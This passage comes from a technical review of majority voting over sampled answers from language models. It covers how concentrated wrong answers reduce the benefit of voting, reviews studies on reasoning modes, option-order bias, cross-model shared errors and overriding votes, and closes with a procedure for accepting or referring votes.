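The index also gives a rough estimate of how often a model must be right for a large vote to succeed. Let c be the index and m the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. With many samples, c is the sum of the squared shares of the wrong answers, so m must lie between c and √c. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, that answer wins when p > m(1 − p). It therefore always wins when p > √c / (1 + √c) and always loses when p < c / (1 + c). With an index of 0.1, the right answer always wins if its probability is above about 24%. With an index of 0.6, it always loses below 37.5% and is certain to win only above about 44%.

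### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing such a model with one that answers directly can't show whether the reasoning makes errors more alike, because the two usually also differ in training and size. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can each run with or without reasoning on the same weights.

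The study used 1,171 questions from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open answers. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four answer options, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten. The models answered each question eight times at a temperature of 0.6. Two Qwen3 models produced half of the 74,944 samples, and four models from the Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families produced the rest. The table shows the average collision index for Qwen3, counting only questions with at least two wrong samples.

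| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. But they aren't fully independent, because they involve only two models. Four of the ten differences could be due to chance when taken alone, so the evidence for an effect is that all ten are in the same direction.

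Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which complicates the comparison. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had at least two wrong samples on 117 questions without reasoning and 25 with it. Those 25 may have been harder questions with more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on only the questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, and the median difference fell only from 0.133 to 0.124.

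Althoubi also points out that Qwen3-8B gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. This is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to produce different wrong answers. About 4% of Qwen3-8B's samples were wrong with reasoning, compared with 16% without.

The multiple-choice results don't have that weakness, because both modes choose from the same options. If all wrong answers were equally common, the index would be about 0.33 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.11 on MMLU-Pro. It was far higher even without reasoning, and reasoning raised it further. Althoubi argues that a preference for certain option positions can't explain the rise, because the weights and the question stay the same. That doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because switching reasoning on could change how strongly the model favours a position.

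The other models mostly fit the pattern. On MATH-500, all four models that reasoned had a higher index (0.480 to 0.707) than the four that didn't (0.297 to 0.441), counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model. On each multiple-choice test, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of 16 pairings. These results compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't imply that longer reasoning always concentrates errors more. Althoubi cites work in which forcing a model to continue past its usual stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

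#### Fewer questions where errors matter

Whether the wrong samples match hardly matters if most samples are right, so Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right. On average, these made up 36.9% of the questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, a 2.7-fold reduction. The reduction ranged from 1.4-fold for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond to 6.5-fold for Qwen3-32B on AMC.

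Althoubi describes these as the questions where answer diversity can determine the result. But the count includes questions that every sample gets wrong, which voting cannot correct.

Reasoning thus makes the remaining errors harder to outvote, but it also leaves fewer of them. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning and from 84.4% to 89.4% without. The gain was three times as large without reasoning, but there were also three times as many errors to correct. Voting removed 31% of the errors with reasoning and 32% without, so the smaller gain in points does not mean that reasoning made voting much less effective.

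A more direct test is how often the vote is right on questions where only a minority of the samples are right. Across all eight models, the rate was 9.8% with reasoning and 14.4% without. More concentrated errors would produce this difference, but the reasoning models had few such questions, and Althoubi treats the result as supporting evidence only. On at most 0.2% of questions, the vote was wrong even though most samples were right.

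### Giving confident samples more weight

One possible remedy is to give more weight to samples that seem more likely to be right. Althoubi tried six signals, including the probabilities of the answer tokens, the length of the solution and the number of hedging words such as "maybe". A seventh method combined all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this made 280 comparisons with plain voting.

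None showed a statistically significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five passed the usual threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of cases, and in the remaining 1,010 the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting may have a slight benefit that the tests were too small to detect, but an operator could expect little from it. Wang and colleagues also found no advantage in weighting by length-adjusted probability in their older experiment with PaLM, described earlier.

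Concentrated errors help to explain this. If seven of eight samples give the same wrong answer, the eighth needs more than seven times their average weight to win. The weights also have to favour correct answers. In the combined method for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer tokens counted in an answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. One explanation is that, with reasoning on, the model has already settled on an answer before writing it down, so the probability shows how firmly it has settled rather than how likely it is to be right. In the 32B model, a high probability counted against the answer in both modes, much more strongly with reasoning on.

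Althoubi tested weighting the samples but did not test discarding suspicious ones before the vote. Eight samples per question is also few for some uses of voting.

### Errors that fill every sample

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer to a question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. To find such errors, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 for each question that greedy decoding got wrong. They counted an error as self-consistent if a program that compares pairs of texts classified all 15 samples as having the same meaning as the greedy answer.

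All 15 samples will rarely agree on a wrong answer unless each sample is very likely to give it. If each had an 80% chance of giving that answer, all 15 would agree only 3.5% of the time. For them to agree half the time, that chance would have to be about 95%. Extra votes are therefore very unlikely to correct these errors.

Researchers counted self-consistent errors, in which a model's samples agree on the same wrong answer, in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. An operator who moves to a larger model may get fewer wrong answers overall but find that voting corrects a smaller proportion of them.

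Tan and colleagues also tested programs designed to detect errors without access to the right answer. They scored each program by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions.

| Detection method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
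|---|---|---|
| Variety of meanings among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's internal states added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The first method works well when errors vary but is no better than guessing when all the samples agree. The classifiers did better, but they require labelled examples and access to a model's internal states, which many users of hosted models don't have.

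### Agreement caused by the order of the options

Samples can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the question's content. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from the GPT-4.1 family. Each participant drew 50 samples per question on GPQA-Diamond and AIME.

Higher agreement did not mean higher accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. On average, 89% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the most common answer, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but that answer was correct 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a strong majority for a wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts.

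Ding tested how much the position of the options mattered by taking 48 of the questions and drawing 50 samples with the original order and with each of two random orders. A model that recognised the right answer should have chosen the same content wherever it appeared. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models also chose option D less often than expected, about 15% of the time instead of 25%.

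When the options were put in random order, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. With only 48 questions, chance could explain much of the drop. A bias against option D doesn't explain it, because each letter was the right answer to 12 questions in both orders. How often the content of the chosen option changed is better evidence of a position effect.

When sampled answers to a multiple-choice question are put to a vote, the operator can shuffle the options for each sample and count votes by the content of the option instead of its letter. If the model tends to pick a particular letter, those votes are then spread over several answers. Shuffling doesn't help when the model favors a wrong option because of its content.

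Ding also compared prompts with and without a request for written reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the request raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority from 52% to 58%, while average agreement hardly changed, at 80% and 79%. Ding measured agreement over all the samples rather than only the wrong ones, so this doesn't contradict Althoubi's result. It does show that asking for reasoning can improve a vote without making the samples agree more.

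### A strong preference is usually enough

If a model assigns a high probability to one wrong answer, samples drawn independently will often agree on it. This is a simpler explanation for the agreement than the samples having influenced one another.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement this explains. They had several runs for each question, where a run is one complete set of samples with its own vote. The test works as follows:

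1. Set aside a run in which the vote was wrong.
2. Use the other runs on that question to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each of the wrong ones.
3. Simulate many new runs by drawing independent votes with those probabilities.
4. Keep the simulated runs in which a wrong answer wins, and compare the size of its majority with the real one.

The result is a ratio:

coverage = winning share in simulated wrong votes / winning share in real wrong votes

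Both shares are averages. A coverage of 1 means a fixed preference for each question accounts for all the agreement. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, the winning wrong answer had about 86% of the real samples and 79% of the simulated ones, which gives a coverage of about 0.92.

The researchers reused Ding's data for the GPT-4.1 family. They collected their own samples from five Qwen and Gemma models, using one fixed prompt and four runs of 32 samples per question.

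| Models | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Qwen and Gemma models | 1.00 to 1.01 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

Values slightly above 1 come from estimating the preferences from only a few runs, so a fixed preference explains essentially all of the agreement for the Qwen and Gemma models. This is expected because samples from an unchanged prompt are independent.

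The lower values for GPT-4.1 could come from a difference between the models or in how the data were collected, and Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two. Ding's participants each wrote their own prompt, so the preferences in one person's run may poorly predict those in another's. When the researchers let preferences vary between runs, the simulation produced more agreement than they had observed on AIME. Varying preferences could therefore explain the gap, though this doesn't prove that they do.

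With GPT-4.1-mini, the winning answer changed between paired runs on the same question in 40% of cases on GPQA-Diamond and 82% on AIME. A clear majority in one run may therefore not hold in a second run with another prompt.

The study doesn't explain why a model favors a wrong answer. The cause could be the model's training, a misleading question or something else in the prompt.

### Polling different models

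If one model keeps giving the same wrong answer, an operator might ask several models instead, but this helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. Each model answered each question once at a temperature of zero.

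When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper doesn't report how often this would happen by chance. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time, so 87% probably reflects a real tendency to share mistakes, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But voting would help someone who would otherwise choose a model at random, because the 15 models averaged 74.6% and the vote beat 11 of them.

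A comparison with independent voters shows the effect of shared errors more clearly. If 15 models were each right 74.6% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions. The actual vote scored about 14 points lower. Some of this gap may come from faulty or unanswerable questions. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document the models didn't have or on a very recent ruling, and one had an error in an answer option.

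The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the figure is weak evidence of what the models know.

Ding also found shared errors between models from different companies, in a smaller test that did account for chance. The test compared GPT-4.1's majority answers with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA-Diamond questions.

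| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The results for Haiku and Sonnet are unlikely to be due to chance, but the Opus result could be. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and some of these may have a wrong answer in the key.

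Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Their questions required free-text answers, which allow many more possible errors than a four-option test. Their criterion was also stricter, since the second model had to repeat the error in every sample. A second model is therefore more likely to expose an error on free-text questions, and agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct answer on multiple-choice questions.

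### How noisy demonstrations could concentrate errors

None of these five studies put noisy demonstrations in the prompt, so any conclusion drawn from them about noisy demonstrations is an inference. Althoubi used ordinary benchmark questions, as did Tan and colleagues. Ding's participants asked for an answer directly or with written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave no examples in their own tests, and Manrique and colleagues used detailed instructions.

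A false step in a demonstration can plausibly cause samples to agree on a wrong answer, because the model may copy a faulty method, such as adding in base 10, in every sample. An irrelevant fact, such as one about the Earth's oceans, doesn't suggest any particular wrong answer, so the errors it causes should vary more.

Two earlier results fit this account. In Zhou and colleagues' base-9 tests, voting alone added 10.0 points on average when the noise was irrelevant and 5.4 when it was inaccurate, though the smaller gain could also be because the undefended model was already much less accurate with inaccurate steps. In Jiao and colleagues' arithmetic task, most of the errors that a corrupted demonstration caused in Qwen3-4B followed that demonstration's rule. Repeated samples that followed such a rule would give the same wrong answer, but they didn't measure agreement among samples.

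Althoubi's findings suggest that a reasoning model might make fewer errors with noisy demonstrations, but the remaining errors would be harder to outvote. Nobody seems to have tested this.

An operator can test whether suspect demonstrations push samples towards shared mistakes by calculating the collision index on questions with known answers, once with clean demonstrations and once with the suspect ones. The comparison should use only questions with at least two wrong samples in each run, as in Althoubi's second analysis. If the index is clearly higher with the suspect demonstrations, they are causing shared mistakes, and repairing them will probably help more than adding votes.

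With several contexts, the operator can also find out where the matching errors come from. Suppose two contexts each produce four samples for 62 + 58:

| Context | Final answers | Matching pairs among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 131, 131, 121, 141 | 0 of 1 |
| Second | 120, 120, 120, 131 | 3 of 3 |

Three of the four pairs of wrong answers from the same context match, but none of the six pairs from different contexts do. One question proves little, but the same pattern over a few hundred questions would suggest that the errors come from particular rewrites, in which case using more contexts should help. If wrong answers match about as often between contexts as within them, the cause is probably the model's own bias or something the contexts share, and adding more contexts of the same kind won't help.

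## Detecting or overruling a wrong majority

In normal use, an operator has to accept or reject the result of a vote without knowing the right answer. Even a large majority can be wrong, so the operator needs either a signal that separates correct results from wrong ones or a second method that corrects wrong results without overturning correct ones.

### How often voting makes an answer worse

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, drawing 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna counted a question as a backfire if a vote over 64 samples had a lower expected accuracy than a single sample.

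| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions that backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| 95% interval for that share | 49.5% to 63.6% | 59.1% to 71.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can harm most questions and still raise the average if the gains are larger than the losses. Here are two invented questions with four options each:

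| | Samples with the right answer | Samples with the leading wrong answer | Vote over 64 is right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 20% | 50% | Almost never | −20 points |
| Question B | 50% | 20% | Almost always | +50 points |

If a test has three questions like A for every two like B, voting lowers accuracy on 60% of the questions but raises average accuracy from 32% to 40%.

A backfire can also be very small, since voting can lower accuracy by at most 2 points on a question where only 2% of the samples are right. The backfire rates are close to the share of questions on which the vote was wrong, 63.1% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama, so they mainly reflect how hard the test was for these models. A model that did well on the test would have a much lower rate. An operator who must treat every question the same way should decide by the average result, which favoured voting here.

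### Three signals from the model's own samples

If an operator could tell which questions voting harms, they could use a single sample for those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of samples for each question would add roughly 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's. But making that choice perfectly requires knowing the right answers, so Bahuguna looked for a signal to use instead.

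#### Agreement

The agreement rule drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least 75% of them gave it. Otherwise, it took a vote over 64 samples. It scored 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, almost the same as always voting over 64, but used only 63% and 71% as many samples, respectively. None of the 22 versions of the rule did meaningfully better than a plain vote.

An operator could also use agreement to decide when to give no answer. The next table shows how often the most common answer was right at each level of agreement.

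| Samples giving the most common answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: right | Llama: questions | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Accepting only votes with at least 75% agreement would raise Qwen's accuracy from 36.9% to 52.5%, but the system would answer just 30% of the questions and still get nearly half of those wrong. For Llama, high agreement didn't help, though 35 questions are too few to show that it made things worse. Bahuguna has no explanation for why agreement fails.

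Larger models can have the same problem. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly, but 60% of their errors were on questions with a consistency score of 0.8 or higher across reworded versions.

#### Token entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so a low value suggests confidence. The entropy rule averaged entropy over the whole solution. In a later set of Qwen samples, solutions averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter. Average entropy was 0.2232 with that token and 0.2237 without it. The rule therefore measured how predictable the wording was, and it did no better than a single sample or a full vote, whichever was better.

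#### The answer-token margin

Bahuguna next measured Qwen's confidence at the answer letter, using 12,672 new samples. The measure was the margin, the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next most probable letter. Among samples that disagreed with the majority, the median margin was at least 20.4, or odds of hundreds of millions to one in favour of the chosen letter. Qwen thus assigned near-certainty to its chosen letter even when its samples gave conflicting answers. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes the letter.

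The margin gave some indication of which questions the model could answer. Across the whole test, it exceeded 10 in 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Within a single question, the difference was −1.4 points (−5.0 to 2.1), so the margin didn't help choose between competing answers. Bahuguna didn't test a complete voting rule based on the margin, and a rule that used only extreme margins might still work.

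#### Small models, wide intervals and corrections

The agreement rule scored about the same as voting, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a useful improvement. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna reserved for testing predictions made in advance, the rule achieved 0.8% of the possible improvement over voting for Qwen (95% interval −89.1% to 68.1%) and −1.6% for Llama (−92.9% to 74.2%).

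Neither model does extended reasoning, and Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models through a paid service. One was unavailable, and the other two often ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

Bahuguna has revised the paper twice without changing its main finding about backfires. In the first version, Bahuguna attributed the failure of both rules to confidence that didn't track correctness. Bahuguna withdrew that explanation in the second version because the entropy rule had barely measured confidence in the answer. In the third, Bahuguna withdrew support for a separate comparison of ways to choose the number of samples, because its three results held in only 8, 14 and 14 of 20 repeat runs. Bahuguna also disclosed that three questions used to form the hypotheses had ended up in the set reserved for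 testing them.

### Counting rescued and spoiled answers

A method that overrules the vote can rescue a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, count the two separately:

change in accuracy = (rescued − spoiled) / number of questions

Suppose a method corrects 12 of 300 answers and spoils 9 others. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but nine users who would have received a right answer now get a wrong one.

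They tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. For each question, they took a vote over 16 solutions, then generated eight more answers and overruled the vote if enough of these agreed on a different answer. The extra answers came from the same model reasoning again, from programs that the same model wrote and the researchers ran, or from a separate helper model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the models or pairs of models.

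| Extra answers that must agree | Same model reasons again | Same model's programs | More accurate helper | Less accurate helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +8.6 | −1.2 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | +5.0 | −0.7 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.5 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

When five programs had to agree, the method corrected 2.81 of every 100 answers and changed 0.67 from right to wrong. With six, it corrected slightly fewer, 2.59, and changed none from right to wrong. But when all eight had to agree, the programs overruled the vote on only eight different questions, which is too few to show that the method is safe.

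More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. When the vote was wrong, the new solutions failed to reach five matching answers in 60% of cases, confirmed the wrong answer in 31%, and overruled it in only 4.5%.

The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared among the 16 solutions 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present in only 43% of cases (interval 32% to 56%). Choosing among the original samples cannot fix the other errors, so they need a method that can produce a new answer.

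#### Using the better model alone

A more accurate helper can raise a weaker model's score substantially without the combination beating the helper alone. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 69.6% alone and 83.6% when Qwen3-30B could overrule it with five matching answers. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B solutions, without the smaller model, scored 84.0%, so the smaller model's 16 solutions took extra computation without improving accuracy. An operator with access to a better model should therefore test it alone before building a combination.

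Ma and Zhang reused stored answers and chose the balanced set of 150 questions after seeing results for a larger set. The gains from programs were similar on the larger set, but all the questions were in mathematics, where a program can often calculate the answer directly.

### Training a program to rank the answers

When the right answer is present but has too few votes, a better selection method could find it. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small program on questions with known answers to rank the answers sampled for each question. It uses five measurements:

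- the length of the answer
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers, weighted by votes
- how well the least typical step in each solution fits the rest of that solution
- how many intermediate stages the solutions for that answer have in common

The experiments used up to 99 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 and two factual tests, PopQA and HotpotQA. PopQA's questions are about people, places and works, while HotpotQA's questions require several facts. The table shows the gain over plain voting with the same number of samples.

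| Test | Gain with 5 samples | Gain with 99 samples |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| HotpotQA | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| MATH500 | 4.8% | 3.6% |

These are relative gains, so a 6.8% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% by only 2.7 points. The savings in computation are clearer, since ranking with 18 samples beat plain voting with 99 on PopQA.

The ranking program has to suit the task, since versions trained on either of the factual tests did much worse on mathematics than one trained on mathematics. With another model, Olmo-3-7B, ranking helped more on MATH500, where the majority was often wrong because solutions had stopped before reaching a final answer. Replacing incomplete solutions before the vote, as described earlier, would be a simpler way to fix some of these errors. Marina and colleagues also report that the ranking program often failed to pick a right answer even when the samples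 contained one.

Training on past disagreements can also help when several models debate a question. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models debated, and the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases where they disagreed. A small trained program decided when to side with the minority, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct. A language model acting as judge found more of the correct minority answers, but it overturned so many correct majority answers that accuracy fell.

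### Evidence from the model and evidence from outside

Methods that reuse a model's own judgement can at best make better use of what the model already knows. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, tried many, including having the model review its answers, and found that most did more harm than good to an already strong vote. Their final method keeps the majority answer unless further attempts by the same model favour the runner-up strongly enough:

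score = ln((b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)) + r_f × ln((f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)) + r_g × ln((g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1))

Here b₁ and b₂ are the original vote counts for the majority answer and the runner-up. The counts f come from new solutions in which the model first describes what the question asks for. The counts g come from solutions that start from a description of one of the two interpretations. The weights r_f and r_g fall when many of the new solutions reach neither answer. The runner-up wins if the score is above zero.

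In one of the paper's examples, the majority led by 18 votes to 4, but the new solutions favoured the runner-up by 13 to 8 and 4 to 0. With both weights at 1, the three terms are about −1.3, 0.4 and 1.6, which add up to about 0.7, so the runner-up wins. On high-school mathematics questions, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 4 points, roughly 22% of the possible gain.

*When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* tested five of a model's own signals, and none gave a reliable improvement. One was a vote over 17 more samples from the same model on mathematics problems. The vote was right 63.9% of the time, no better than the 64.1% for a single sample.

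Ranking relies partly on outside information. Its measurements come from the model's samples, but training uses known answers to identify which patterns tend to accompany right answers.

#### Another model as a checker

A different model adds new information, but it helps only if it is accurate on the questions where its verdict changes the result. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* tested this by replacing one of seven votes with a checker's verdict, which can change the outcome only when the vote is 4–3. With gpt-4o-mini voting and the more accurate DeepSeek-V4-Flash checking, accuracy on these close votes rose by 24.2 points. Close votes made up 59 of the 570 votes, so overall accuracy rose by about 2.5 points. When the models swapped roles, accuracy on close votes fell by 11.2 points.

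The experiment scored every vote as right or wrong, which requires knowing the correct answer. When the researcher instead counted the votes for each answer, as a real system would, the loss shrank to 0.9 points and could have been due to chance, but the gain with the better checker remained.

A checker's overall accuracy can also be misleading. In a programming test, gpt-4.1-mini was right 87.0% of the time overall but only 35.7% on close votes. There were only 14 close votes, but a question that divides one model could plausibly be hard for another too. An operator should therefore score a checker separately on close votes.

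#### Running code

A short program can calculate directly that 62 + 58 in base 9 is 131. The program doesn't read the demonstrations, so a false step in them can't affect it. If most samples end in 120, the mismatch shows that the majority is wrong. But a model that writes the program may use the wrong base, so the operator should keep the noisy demonstrations out of that prompt too.

Ma and Zhang have some evidence that running the code matters. In an earlier version of their test, overruling gpt-oss-20b's votes with the output of its programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points. When the model had to predict the output of the same programs instead, its predictions never overruled the vote. The gain came from only five different questions, so it needs confirmation.

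A program can also run correctly and still fail to answer the question. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. The system drew 50 queries per question, grouped them by their results and answered only when the largest group was big enough. The researchers set the threshold to limit wrong answers to 10% of all questions, counting a query as right if it returned the expected result on one database. But a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. When two experts judged the queries, wrong answers came to 20.0% and 17.2% of all questions for the two models they checked.

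Testing each query on many databases was stricter, but the experts still judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed to be wrong. An estimated 17.5% of the questions had faulty reference queries, so some rejected answers were probably right. Before the operator relies on a checker, a person should read a sample of the answers it accepts and rejects.

#### Consulting a trusted source

For factual questions, the operator can require each answer to come with a passage from a trusted source, such as the current text of a law. A program can confirm that the passage occurs in the source, but a person or a tested checker has to judge whether it supports the answer. A missing passage is a good reason to refer the question, even if every sample agrees.

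### How many questions to refuse

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard terms for systems that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those questions. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

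Some published limits use a different definition. The 10% limit in the database study applied to all questions, with refusals counted as harmless. A system that refuses half the questions and gets 20% of the rest wrong would meet that limit, because it answers only 10% of all questions wrongly. An operator should check which definition a claimed limit uses.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of questions a system must refuse to reach a target error rate among its answers:

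minimum share refused = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Here μ is the error rate when the system answers every question, and α is the target error rate, which must be lower than μ. If a vote is wrong on 22% of questions and the target is 10%, the system must refuse at least 13.3% of questions. That minimum assumes a perfect signal, which flags only wrong answers. A real signal also flags some right answers, so the system must refuse more.

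For Qwen on GPQA Diamond, where the vote was wrong 63.1% of the time, the minimum would be 59%. A better model or better demonstrations would help more here than a stricter threshold.

### A procedure for accepting or referring votes

1. **Log the full vote.** Record the number of votes for each answer, the context of each sample, any unreadable answers, and the versions of the model and demonstrations. A record such as "131: 6, 120: 3, 121: 1" is much more useful than the winner alone.
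2. **Test on known answers.** Use a few hundred questions like those the system will receive, with the same number of samples as in normal use. Check the recorded answers first.
3. **Compare one sample with many.** For each question, the share of right samples estimates the accuracy of a single sample. If 3 of 10 are right and the vote is wrong, voting has lowered accuracy on that question from 30% to zero. Average the changes over all questions, and count how many went up or down. If the average doesn't rise, the extra samples aren't worth their cost.
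4. **Test any method that overrules the vote.** Count the answers it rescues and spoils, and compare its accuracy with that of the best available model alone.
5. **Set a threshold for accepting votes.** Start with unanimous votes and relax the requirement one step at a time. Stop before the test results no longer support the target error rate.
6. **Decide what happens to refused questions.** The system can run a program or consult a source if either has passed its own test. Otherwise it should refer the question to a person or return no answer.
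7. **Keep checking accepted answers.** Have a person review a random sample each month, including unanimous votes, since a shared mistake may leave no disagreement to notice.

The table below applies step 5 to invented results for 300 questions, with ten samples per question and a target error rate of 10%. The last column gives the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 10%. The operator accepts a threshold only if this chance is below 10%.

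| Votes required for the leading answer | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate | Chance of so few errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 2% |
| At least 9 | 165 | 10 | 6.1% | 5% |
| At least 8 | 200 | 18 | 9.0% | 37% |
| Any number | 300 | 66 | 22.0% | Over 99% |

The operator should require nine votes. The error rate with eight is below 10%, but that could easily be luck. This rule refers 135 questions, or 45%, far more than the theoretical minimum of 13.3%. If that is too many for the available staff, the operator needs a better signal, a more accurate system or a less demanding target.

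*BARS* (2026) proposes a rule for systems that have a fixed sampling budget and can answer, stop early or refuse. The rule is meant to identify the model's majority answer reliably, so it can't replace a test against known answers.

A threshold also applies only to questions like those in the test. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another on which the model's error rate was above the target, the thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. The operator should repeat the test whenever the questions, model or demonstrations change.

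The log and the tests can also help to find the cause of bad votes:

| Sign | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy falls as the number of samples rises | The model's most probable answer is often wrong | Change the demonstrations or the model |
| Large wrong majorities appear with the suspect demonstrations but not with clean ones | The demonstrations teach a shared mistake | Repair or remove them |
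| The same wrong answer keeps coming from one context | A bad rewrite | Replace that rewrite |
| The right answer is usually missing from the samples | The model can't find it with this prompt | Use a program, a source or a better model |
| The right answer is often present but loses | Counting votes selects badly | Test a trained ranker |
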